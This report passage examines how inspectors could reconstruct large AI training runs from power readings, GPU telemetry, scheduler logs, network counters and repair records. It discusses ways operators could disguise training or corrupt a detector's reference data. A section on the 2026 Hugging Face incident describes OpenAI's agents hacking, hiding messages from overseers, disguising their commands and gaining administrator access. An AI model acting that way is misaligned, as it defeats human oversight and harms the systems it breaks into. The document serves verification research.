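A meter on the whole facility is the easiest to install, but its readings are the hardest to interpret because they combine the large run with everything else on the site. Kimpson and colleagues used a simulated data center where one large job accounts for 90% of the AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and the task is to tell which from five minutes of power readings.

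Looking for a cycle at one exact frequency works poorly because iteration length drifts. One overheated accelerator or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of simulated runs without drift, but only 59% of those whose rate typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second.

The better method follows the cycle as it drifts. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, it calculates how strongly power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and divides each result by the frame's median. The logarithm of that ratio is the contrast. An algorithm then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

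score = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Each move to a neighboring frequency carries a one-point penalty, so the path can follow a strong cycle as it drifts but gains little by jumping between random peaks. The best path in one inference example scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The team set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference records would exceed it. At that setting, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them.

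A meter needs at least two readings a second for this, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, even with 20 readings a second. A one-second average covers both the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, which cancels most of the difference between them. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

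The method still detected 87% of simulated runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise the team found. In small-scale tests, the disguised training needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. With that overhead, the example run would use about 350 GWh instead of 181, making the electricity record harder to explain.

The meter's location also matters, because batteries between it and the accelerators can flatten the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery itself would still record the cycle, since the battery has to charge and discharge at the same rate. For a past run, this helps only if the battery's controller saved readings often enough to show the cycle.

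The 96% figure comes entirely from simulated power. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but the team built the inference half itself and has not compared it with measured traces. Power draw at a real site might be more or less noisy.

### Clues from individual accelerators

Measuring one accelerator at a time removes the noise from the rest of the site, but it may also remove the main sign of training. An accelerator that trains a small model alone doesn't exchange gradients with other accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power of a single A100 drawing about 370 watts by only a few watts.

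Faster readings reveal other differences. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a magnetic sensing coil around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, a step that inference lacks. The chip probably spends much of this step waiting for its memory, so its power dips briefly.

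The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, and an improved detector with one additional rule still caught at least 98% of the disguised training.

Their team made sure every training recording contained a complete optimizer update. In a run with ten-second iterations, at least half of five-second recordings would not contain a complete update. The models were also small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, compared with a trillion in the example run.

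Few data centers will have a magnetic coil on every supply cable, but every recent Nvidia accelerator can report its own power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to the host computer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings to distinguish training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest methods of disguising training when its own training data did not include them.

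One reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second cycle, but the nine quantities together contain slower patterns that a single power meter misses. Those changes over time are essential for telling training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari also tried to recognize training from a fixed property, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, but 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell in the same range as training.

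This result looks the most useful for a past run, because an operator may already collect these readings for maintenance. The classifier also stayed above 99% accurate on undisguised work when tested on a GPU model it had not learned from, so an inspector could train one on her own hardware. But no run in the study used more than eight GPUs, so she would be applying it far outside the tested range. She also couldn't treat 50,000 flagged accelerators as 50,000 independent findings, because they would all be running the same software and an error on one could easily repeat on the rest.

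The operator's own software also collects these readings and could replace them with false ones. In a check on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that the GPU's power readings followed those of an external meter fairly closely. An inspector could similarly add up the stored power readings of all the accelerators and compare the total with the utility's record. This would expose a false total, but not false second-by-second readings that add up to the correct total.

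#### Comparing a record with known work

A classifier that learns from examples of both training and inference may fail on a kind of work missing from its examples. Another approach is to model only one kind of work and measure how much a new recording differs from it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tested this on a single GPU, with a model fitted only to the power patterns of training runs from Meta's Llama family. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama pattern, while inference and the training of an image model were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. A developer that trained an unusual model might therefore produce a record that does not look like training.

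For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of supply current on one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The detector learned only from recordings of inference and idle time, which were the activities the operator declared, and gave an alarm when the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

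An alarm from this detector means the work was undeclared, but does not establish that it was training. The detector was also in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work.

Getting the reference recording is the bigger difficulty for an inspector who comes later. She could ask the operator to rerun the inference it claims to have served, then compare the new recording with the stored readings. But Kimpson found that a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. After three months of software updates, the mismatch could be worse, and an honest operator could fail the comparison.

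The operator might also slip some training into the reference. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold cut detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero, without causing more alarms on declared work. The inspector would have to watch the reference being made and then test the detector on training she knows is there.

### From the kind of work to its amount

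Recognizing training does not establish how much of it took place. The operator could admit to a small experiment and claim that the rest was customer traffic. The energy total, which Kimpson and colleagues used to calculate how much computing an operator could hide, sets a limit on the amount of computing but gives little information about its purpose.

The depth of the cycle may connect the two. If power at the example site fell by 21 MW in every iteration, and a synchronous run's power typically falls about 30% during the exchange, then the accelerators working in step drew around 70 MW, which is the draw of the whole cluster. The claimed ten separate runs on 5,000 accelerators each would instead produce ten cycles of about 2 MW, each with its own drift. This is an inference from how synchronous training works, and none of the classification studies tested it. It would also fail at a site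 where batteries made the cycle shallower before it reached the meter.

Measurements of power, memory activity and traffic between chips can also be used to estimate the number of operations directly. In a test on two V100s, Nvidia accelerators from 2017, an estimator that used all three and was calibrated on sample training jobs had a median error of 10.4% on other jobs. Adding the memory and traffic readings to a simple formula based on power made it slightly less accurate, so most of the useful information was in the power. Deliberately unusual jobs raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. For the example run, an estimate 25% too low would be about 1.15×10^26 FLOP, still above the limit, but one 41% too low would be 0.9×10^26, below it. The test also covered only two old chips, while the method would have to work on 50,000 new ones.

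### Which readings would still exist?

All these methods need readings at least about once a second, but the record most likely to survive is a billing meter's 15-minute average. Each average covers 900 one-second cycles or 90 ten-second ones, and an inspector cannot recover the individual cycles from it.

Storage space explains little of the loss. The next table shows how much space 90 days of uncompressed measurements from the example run would take up, assuming two bytes per reading for the current probes and four for the others.

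| Measurement | What it covers | Readings in 90 days | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value every 15 minutes | whole site | 8,640 | 35 kB |
| Two power readings a second | whole site | 16 million | about 60 MB |
| Nine built-in readings a second | all 50,000 accelerators | 3.5 trillion | about 14 TB |
| 200,000 current readings a second, as in Kimpson's test | one accelerator | 1.6 trillion | about 3 TB |
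| 10 million current readings a second | one accelerator | 78 trillion | about 155 TB |

The facility record would fit on any phone. All the built-in readings take up fourteen terabytes, the size of one checkpoint, and the example run writes a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An operator could afford to keep either record for years, but it probably has no reason to, because a technician looking for a broken fan rarely needs second-by-second readings from last quarter. Monitoring software commonly replaces old detailed readings with averages.

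The fast current probes, by contrast, produce so much data that nobody is likely to have stored it by accident. Covering the whole cluster at 10 million readings a second would take nearly 8 million TB. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy barely changed when they reduced their data by a factor of 256, because most of the useful variation was at frequencies below about 20,000 cycles a second. The same reduction here would still leave about 600 GB per accelerator, or 30,000 TB for the cluster.

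To separate training from inference, Rahman and Tajdari relied on how the built-in readings changed over time. They deliberately excluded absolute levels of power and memory use, which depend on the chip and the model. One-minute averages preserve those levels but remove most of the changes, so an inspector who had only averages would be left mainly with information that this step of their classifier does not use.

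Complete records may not be necessary, however. Five seconds of built-in readings were enough for 98% accuracy in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. An engineer's fault report to a supplier might include a few minutes of readings from one rack, which could show that the rack was training on that date, but not that it trained for the other 89 days. Fragments from different dates and halls would be better evidence than one long fragment from a single server.

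Long records with little detail may contain clues that nobody has tested. The studies classified periods of five seconds to five minutes, while an inspector is more likely to receive three months of averages. Checkpoints might be visible in those averages. If each checkpoint stops the computing for 30 seconds and lowers the site's power by 60 MW, the 15-minute average falls by 2 MW, or about 2.4%. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, every other reading on the billing meter would be slightly low, and a pattern that lasted through thousands of readings would stand out even among larger random changes. If the software saves checkpoints in the background and stops computing for only three seconds, the dip shrinks to 0.2%. The pattern would also be irregular if the software saved after a fixed number of iterations, because the time per iteration drifts.

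### Slower iterations

The simulated runs complete about one iteration a second. Iterations in very large runs can take much longer, because each one processes more data before the accelerators exchange gradients. If the example run's iterations take ten seconds, its frequency is 0.1 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues searched from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, so their 96% figure does not apply to that run.

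A slower cycle could be easier to find in old records. If the meter requirements scale with the length of the iteration, a ten-second cycle needs a reading every five seconds instead of every half second, and each reading can be an average over up to five seconds. The grid operator's telemetry, with a reading every few seconds, might already be detailed enough. The method would need about 50 minutes of readings instead of five, but a 90-day run lasts much longer than that.

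This simple scaling could be wrong. Fans, pumps and changes in customer demand may vary on a similar timescale and hide the cycle. The small batches within an iteration may also add a faster pattern, like the one Wang and colleagues measured, although different groups of accelerators would not necessarily process their batches in sync. Readings from a real run with a known iteration length would resolve much of this uncertainty.

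### False alarms from other regular work

Any large load with a synchronized, repeating pattern can resemble training in power measurements. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and a faulty-looking oscillation caused by a power controller. They tested three classifiers that each combined several features of the power record, and all three labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

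The 1% false-alarm rate does not cover these cases, because the team measured it only against the kind of inference in its own simulation. Even at that rate, an honest site would produce about 260 false alarms over the 25,920 five-minute periods in 90 days, so a handful of alarms in a quarter would be very weak evidence of training. A cycle that appears in nearly every period for weeks is much harder to explain by chance, but regular batch inference could still produce it. The inspector would then need the job records or network traffic to distinguish training from batch inference.

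One of the simulated loads carried out every step of training and then discarded the update. Kimpson ran the same test on a real chip, and his detector flagged every window. Power measurements can show that the machines did the work of training, but not that anyone kept a model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference that all these methods depend on, because the model runs inference when it attempts tasks and trains only when its weights are updated. None of the studies tested this combination directly.

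Telling training from inference depends heavily on how the operator arranges the work. If the same accelerators alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, the power record contains long periods that look like inference, interrupted by shorter periods of training. The closest evidence for this arrangement is Kimpson's detector, which identified training episodes as short as five seconds between periods of inference, though on one chip, with a small model and complete recordings.

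If separate accelerators make the attempts, a facility meter measures the combined power of a small part of the cluster, which follows a training cycle, and the rest, which draws power irregularly. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues could still detect a run that made up only a fifth of the AI load. However, the rest of that load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and inference on four-fifths of the cluster might hide the cycle better.

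Even with a perfect classifier, an agreement has to state whether the attempts count toward the total. Suppose that 80% of the example run's operations went into attempts and 20% into updates. The updates alone come to about 3×10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the limit, while the whole process comes to 1.5×10^26. If the attempts count, the inspector must also show that a particular period of inference produced attempts for training and not answers for customers, and the two may look identical in the power record.

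The same problem affects a promise to pause reinforcement learning while continuing to serve customers. A detailed power record could show weight updates made during the pause. It probably could not show that the company had spent those weeks generating and storing the model's attempts at tasks so it could train on them as soon as the pause ended.

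## What do job schedulers and cluster-management systems record?

The software that assigns machines to jobs usually stores project names and a list of the machines. Power readings contain neither, though they can show that thousands of accelerators trained in step. If the software's records survive, an inspector can look up which job held which accelerators and when. She then has to check whether the records are complete and true.

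### What one job record holds

On most large clusters, people want more machines than there are, so a program called a scheduler queues their requests and starts each job when enough machines are free. Many research and AI clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler developed by SchedMD. SchedMD's manual page *sacct* lists more than a hundred fields that a job record can contain, a few of which would matter most in the example run.

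| Field | Entry for the example run | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Job name, user and account | the project's internal name, an engineer, a budget | shows whom to interview |
| Submit, start and end times | to the second | dates the work |
| Node list | 6,250 machines, by name | places the work in this building |
| Allocated resources | 50,000 accelerators, if the site counts them | gives the scale |
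| State and exit code | failed, canceled or completed | separates a breakdown from a decision to stop |
| Failed node | the machine whose failure ended the job | can be matched with repair records |
| Consumed energy | joules, if the site measures them | can be compared with the power meters |

No field records whether the job was training or inference. The job's name may suggest which, but whoever submitted the job chose the name. The command that started the job is better evidence, and so is the script the job ran, which Slurm stores only if an administrator has turned that option on.

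Slurm's standard query can also mislead an inspector who doesn't know the program. When a job fails and goes back into the queue, Slurm can create another record under the same job number, but the query shows only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates. A run that restarted hundreds of times could look like one job that lasted an hour.

### How long the records last

Some sites have no job records. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm records no accounting information until an administrator configures it. One documented option, for sites that don't care about utilization, enforces usage limits without storing job records. An operator may therefore have an innocent reason for lacking them, although a company that spends billions on accelerators would normally want to know which team is using them.

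Once accounting is on, Slurm keeps job records, machine outage records and usage summaries indefinitely by default, which helps an inspector. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, it deletes older records only if an administrator sets an age limit, and it doesn't archive them first unless another setting tells it to. Archive files go by default into the computer's temporary directory, which many systems clear automatically. Each file's name includes the period it covers, so a missing file may leave a visible gap in the series.

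Administrators do limit how long records stay in the database, because large databases become slow. Edmon (2022), in *SlurmDB Archive settings?*, posted the settings from a Harvard cluster, which removed every type of record from the database after six months but archived them all. Nielsen (2018), in *Upgrading a slurm on a cluster, 17.02 --> 18.08*, quoted settings from another site, which removed job records after six months and records of machine outages after one month, and archived both. It also removed records of job steps (the separate programs within a job) after six months, without archiving them. Both examples come from academic computing, and AI companies may keep records for longer or shorter periods.

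Usage summaries can outlast the job records. Slurm totals usage by hour, day and month in the background, according to the manual text quoted in SchedMD's *Question about sreport and job timing*, and these totals have their own age limit. If the site counts accelerators, the summaries for the example run would show 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day under one account, or 108 million in total. That would refute the idle claim even after every job record had expired, but not the claim of ten separate runs, which would produce the same total.

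Kubernetes, the other common system, runs software in containers and keeps much less history. By default, it deletes its event records after one hour. It also starts deleting the oldest finished pods (the units in which it runs containers) once more than 12,500 have accumulated. If the example run used one pod per machine, every restart would leave 6,250 finished pods, so the third restart would cause Kubernetes to start deleting those left by the first. Kubernetes keeps an audit log of requests to its control system only if an administrator has configured one. For a past run, an inspector at a Kubernetes site would depend mostly on records the operator had copied into other systems.

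### The example run in the job records

Large runs break down often, and each breakdown can leave a record. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per accelerator, the example run would have

419 × (50,000 ÷ 16,384) × (90 ÷ 54) ≈ 2,100 interruptions,

or about one an hour. Meta's run used H100s, like the example, but it is an old case by now. Better testing and spare parts may have lowered the rate since, while newer machines pack more components that can fail into each rack. If the true rate were half or twice Meta's, the run would have between 1,100 and 4,300 interruptions, which is still far too many to overlook.

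After each failure, the scheduler would replace the broken machine with a spare and restart the job. Successive records would then have the same account and size, and their node lists would share 6,249 of 6,250 names. A chain of 2,100 such records is strong evidence of one run, because unrelated jobs would be unlikely to run on almost exactly the same machines within minutes of each other. The chain may be much shorter if the training software can replace a failed machine and resume without ending the job. The scheduler may then store only a few long jobs, and the restarts appear only in the training program's own log.

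The failures also help rebut the claim that the cluster was running inference. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB in 16-bit numbers, and one machine with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB of memory, so serving the model takes at least four machines. A cluster devoted to serving would run about 1,500 such groups, and a fault would stop only one of them. In synchronous training, a single fault stops all 6,250 machines. If the cluster were split among ten independent training runs, each fault would stop a tenth of it.

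In variant A, the gaps between records last minutes until one lasts five days. The last record before the pause should have the state "canceled" and list no failed machine, which points to a deliberate stop rather than a breakdown. If an engineer queued the next part of the run on the third day of the pause and held it back, its submission time would be two days earlier than its start time. The earlier submission time could matter in a dispute over whether a developer had really stopped or was only waiting for inspectors to leave.

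Restarts also reduce the amount of computing that ends up in the model. Each interruption loses the work done since the last checkpoint, 15 minutes on average in the example, plus the time it takes to start again. If the 90 days include these losses and each interruption loses more than about 21 minutes, the computing that ended up in the model falls below 10^26 FLOP. Meta reported that more than 90% of its training time was effective, which at one interruption every three hours means a loss of less than about 19 minutes each. An operator who argued that lost work should not count would therefore have a serious case, and the inspector would need the restart times to answer it.

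An inspector should be able to find the run easily among other work by sorting the job log by accelerator-hours, which would put the run's records at the top even if they were a small share of the entries. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme dataset, which Vercellino and colleagues describe, covers 880,000 jobs from March to August 2023, including pretraining, fine-tuning and inference. In a log of that size, the example run's 2,100 records would make up only 0.24% of the entries.

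Acme and a similar dataset from Alibaba, which covers 6,500 GPUs over two months, also show that companies and laboratories keep such job histories for months. Both contain too little data on power use to test how well job records agree with electricity records.

Companies that serve models also keep records of inference requests. Vercellino and colleagues list a Microsoft dataset of more than 44 million requests over nine days, an average of 57 a second. An operator who claims that 50,000 accelerators served customers for three months should be able to produce request counts, and probably invoices. A company that ran a model on its own documents would have no customer invoices, but it would still have the documents and the results.

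### Records around the scheduler

Several other systems keep records of the same machines for different purposes. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring database, deletes measurements after 15 days by default. The other retention periods in the next table are assumptions.

| Record | What it adds | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring database | load, temperature and faults of each machine | 15 days in Prometheus by default; averages often longer |
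| Central system log | start-ups, logins and errors on each machine | months or years |
| Provisioning system | which software image went onto which machine, and when | current state, sometimes a history |
| Package and container caches | which versions of the training software the machines fetched | until space runs short |
| Experiment tracker | settings, iteration number and error of the model | until somebody deletes the project |
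| Repair tickets and returned parts | failed machine, serial number and date | years, partly at the supplier |

#### System logs

The logs of Taurus, a research cluster in Dresden, show how complete such records can be. *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits* (Ghiasvand and Ciorba, 2017) examines 13 months of entries from all 2,014 of the cluster's computing nodes. Each node sent its entries to a central collector, which forwarded them to a storage machine that kept one file per node per day. The collection contained 8.6 billion entries and took up 985 GiB. It had 97% of the expected files, and most of the missing ones were from three days affected by scheduled maintenance, an automatic shutdown against overheating, and a failure of the central collector.

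A day counts as complete in the 97% figure if a file exists for it, even if the file lacks some entries, so the true figure may be lower. Taurus was also a university cluster whose operators had no reason to hide their activity. At Taurus's rate, the example run would produce about 560,000 daily files totaling roughly 750 GB, or about a twentieth of one checkpoint, so a lack of space would be a weak reason for deleting them.

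For an inspector, the timing of the entries may be more useful than their content. If 6,250 machines start the same program within a minute, and do so again an hour later, they are probably working on one job. To share this kind of information without exposing users, Ghiasvand and Ciorba replaced names and network addresses with placeholders and then turned each type of message into a short code. An earlier analysis of how failures on Taurus were related gave identical results when repeated on the anonymized logs. An operator worried about trade secrets could offer an inspector logs in this form, although the inspector would need a way to check that nobody had removed entries during the conversion.

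#### Experiment trackers

Engineers use experiment trackers to follow a model's progress, usually by plotting its error against the number of iterations. For an inspector, the iteration count may be the most valuable number on the site, because it leads directly to the amount of computing. For a standard model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

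where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. With a trillion parameters, 33 million tokens per iteration and 780,000 iterations, the result is 1.5×10^26 FLOP. This estimate does not depend on utilization, which caused most of the uncertainty in the energy calculation.

The counter also includes work done at another site. In variant B, the tracker at the second site would start near iteration 390,000 instead of zero, with the low error of a model already well into training. An inspector who saw only that site would learn that about half the run was missing. The operator could have renumbered the iterations, but the error would still start suspiciously low. Some companies rent their tracker from an outside provider, which may then hold a record of the site's activity that the operator doesn't control.

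#### Repairs

Failed hardware goes back to the supplier, which leaves evidence outside the data center. If a third of the example run's interruptions led to a returned accelerator, the supplier would have received about 700 of them, each with a serial number and often a fault report. The number of returns is weak evidence of training because chips also fail during inference, but the times of the faults could be stronger evidence.

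When a machine fails during synchronous training, the whole cluster draws less power until the job restarts. Even a three-minute stop would lower a 15-minute reading on the utility's meter by about 15 MW. With one interruption an hour, roughly a quarter of all readings would be low, so the load would be less steady than the 84 MW assumed for the example. If the supplier has 20 fault reports with reliable times and all of them fall in low readings, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. If the cluster were running inference, as claimed, each fault would have stopped about four machines and lowered the power by about 50 kW, too little to notice.

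The match uses only records from the supplier and the utility, so it would work even if the operator had kept no records. Nobody seems to have tried it. It would fail if engineers recorded the times of faults hours later, or if batteries or dummy calculations filled in the dips in power. An electrical disturbance on the site could also damage chips and lower the power at the same moment, so the inspector should exclude faults that coincide with such a disturbance.

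### When the records disagree

An operator who changes one record has to change every other record that overlaps with it. If the operator deletes the example run from the job database, the usage summaries may still contain 108 million accelerator-hours that no remaining job accounts for. The system logs still show 6,250 supposedly idle machines starting programs every hour, and the job numbers have gaps where the deleted jobs were. Slurm can also write a separate list of completed jobs to a text file. One accounting database can serve several clusters, so in variant B a database at the second site might contain the jobs from both sites.

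Relabeling the jobs as inference avoids the missing numbers, but the jobs would still occupy the whole cluster and stop whenever one machine failed, and no customer requests would match them. Slurm's administration tool lets staff edit a job's comment and one of its exit codes afterward. An inspector should give those fields less weight than the times and node lists, although somebody with full control of the database could change any of them. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes, would settle many of these doubts.

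Scheduler records can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. Slurm holds new records in a queue when its database is down and begins to drop them if the queue fills up. In the mailing-list exchange *slurmdbd not showing job accounting* (Botsch, 2018), an administrator other than Botsch explains that jobs without a recorded end can greatly slow Slurm's hourly summaries. In a 2019 support case, SchedMD investigated why a site was missing more than eight months of accounting data although its database still held 11.7 million job records. The support engineer suspected a fault in the program that calculates the summaries. An inspector who found the same mismatch at a suspect's data center might easily mistake it for fraud.

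Checking whose records are missing can help show whether the loss was accidental. A crash or a full queue loses the records of everyone who used the cluster during those hours, as happened on three days at Taurus. A 90-day gap in one account's records is much harder to explain as an accident if other accounts' records are intact. Accidents also tend to leave other evidence, such as a maintenance notice or a complaint emailed by a user whose job disappeared.

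### A reconstruction with the operator's help

The investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents show how well outsiders can reconstruct past activity on an AI cluster when the operator cooperates. The investigators had to deal with missing and unreliable records, and an investigation of training compute would face similar problems.

Hugging Face, working from outside, says it recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had its own alerts, preserved storage from an internal software repository, and files from an account the agents had used on an outside service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the overlap between the two investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among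 the preserved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's repository server. An inspector could similarly link the two sites of variant B by finding a rare identifier in the records of both.

OpenAI then let in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on the premises over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, and a copy of a software cache in which the agents had hidden more than 70,000 messages and files.

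The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest had disappeared when containers reset. An inspector of a training run could use the same test by randomly sampling events, such as hardware faults, from one system and checking how many appear in another.

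Some of the records were false. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately disguised, though the investigators found only small and obvious experiments. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board but could not rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access by July 19 and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. An inspector should therefore copy the records before anyone with a motive to change them has had administrator access for long, but this is impossible at a hostile data center, where the operator has always had that access.

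OpenAI also influenced what the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a broader set of 1,196 after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI also limited the review to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start but saw only one transcript from before a wipe on July 6. An inspector looking for a secret run would have to choose the dates herself, or she might receive complete records for the wrong period.

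Another obstacle was the volume of material, which meant that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Job records are much easier to work with because a few thousand rows of dates, machines and accounts fit in a spreadsheet.

OpenAI destroyed some potential evidence in its emergency response when it reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage. These are sensible steps after a break-in, and OpenAI had preserved some of the files first, but a dishonest operator could use the same steps to explain why it has no old records. An agreement could require operators to copy the logs before a rebuild and to report the rebuild when it happens.

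Inspectors may have better records of reinforcement learning, even though a model's attempts at tasks can look like ordinary inference in a power record. OpenAI's report describes what individual agents did during training runs on May 8 and May 12, more than two months before the investigation started. The company also reviewed millions of attempts from past training and evaluation runs, so it had evidently stored them in bulk. An inspector with access to a similar archive could count the attempts and see which ones belonged to training.

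However, OpenAI had trouble establishing what was running on its own machines. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the affected family of models was shut down. Six days later, the company found and stopped another copy from the same family that had been handling a small amount of traffic. A developer could therefore announce a complete pause in good faith and be wrong. An inspector who found one job still running would need to know its size before treating it as evidence of cheating.

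## What do network records keep, and can they tie two sites to one run?

Accelerators in synchronous training exchange gradients in every iteration, so the equipment that carries this traffic gives an inspector another way to check the job records. A large data center has an internal network that joins the accelerators and a much smaller external one that leads to the company's other sites and the internet. Internal traffic can help an inspector show that the work was training. External traffic matters most in variant B, where neither site exceeded the limit alone and the inspector has to show that both halves were part of one run.

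### What the equipment counts

Every port on a network switch counts the traffic that passes through it. For InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, Nvidia lists counters for the data and packets a port sent and received, for errors, and for the time it had data waiting but could not send any. These counters are running totals and don't record what the data contained or where it went.

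Such counts normally sit in working memory, so a restart or loss of power sets them to zero, and an administrator can clear them with a command. Later jobs only add to them. If nothing has reset a switch's counters since the run began, their totals still include the run's traffic, mixed with everything that followed. This works only with 64-bit counters, because InfiniBand's original 32-bit counters stop at about 17 GB, which the example run would reach within three iterations.

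A running total has no dates, but network-management software can add them. Nvidia's program, UFM, saves the statistics of all ports in a database, by default every five minutes. Nvidia estimates that readings every 30 seconds for 500 machines with eight ports each take up 36 GB in 30 days. By that estimate, 90 days of five-minute readings for the example run's 6,250 machines would take up about 135 GB, or 1% of one checkpoint.

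Network cards in the servers keep similar counts. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.2 LTS (2025 LTS U2)* (2026), the counters for RDMA, a fast way to copy data directly between machines' memories, are available only through files that the running operating system generates. The counts are lost at shutdown unless monitoring software has copied them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* states that virtual machines cannot see a card's physical port counters. A developer that rents virtual machines therefore cannot read these counts directly, but the cloud company that owns the hardware can, so it is a useful second source.

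Routers on the external network can save flow records. Each record lists the two addresses that communicated, the start and end times, and the number of bytes transferred. The retention periods below are assumptions about ordinary sites.

| Record | Content | Holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and network-card counters | running totals for each port | operator | until a restart, power loss or manual reset |
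| Network-management database | the same totals every few minutes | operator | weeks to a year |
| Router flow records | addresses, times and bytes | operator | days to months |
| Carrier's port readings | total bytes, often every five minutes | carrier | a year or more, because they support bills |
| Carrier's flow records | addresses, times and bytes, often from a sample of packets | carrier | days to months |

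### The example run's internal traffic

Suppose that 512 accelerators share each copy of the model, so that the cluster holds 97 copies and has a few hundred accelerators to spare. Each accelerator is then responsible for about 2 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 3.9 GB at two bytes each. In the common ring method, partial sums travel around the copies once to add up the gradients and once more to distribute the result, so each accelerator sends nearly twice that amount:

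2 × (96 ÷ 97) × 3.9 GB ≈ 7.7 GB per iteration

With ten-second iterations, this averages 0.77 GB per second. Over the run's 780,000 iterations, each accelerator sends about 6 PB (6,000 TB), not counting the intermediate results that the 512 accelerators of one copy pass to each other.

Serving text requires far less network traffic than exchanging gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a large language model handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, at two bytes per token. At that rate, an accelerator would handle about 156 GB of text in 90 days, roughly 1/39,000 of the gradient traffic.

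Sarbakysh and Moskvin also compared training and inference traffic between two machines with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kB per second and image generation peaked at around 700 kB per second. Loading a model before serving it briefly exceeded their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, but this happened once and in one direction. They used five-minute averages, and UFM saves its readings every five minutes by default, so an old UFM database might be detailed enough to repeat the comparison.

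Their study tested the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, and Scher supervised it. It used only four accelerators, and its main language-model test ran on a single machine. The comparison is harder for large serving systems, which spread one model over many machines.

Traffic is also a poor measure of how much computing a run did. If the example run processed 60 million tokens per iteration instead of 33 million, it would need only about 430,000 iterations for the same total, and each accelerator would send 3.3 PB instead of 6. Some switches add up gradients themselves, which can halve the traffic again. An inspector who knows the model's size, the tokens per iteration and the communication method can calculate the number of iterations from the bytes sent. Without that information, her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, too much to tell whether the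 example run exceeded the limit.

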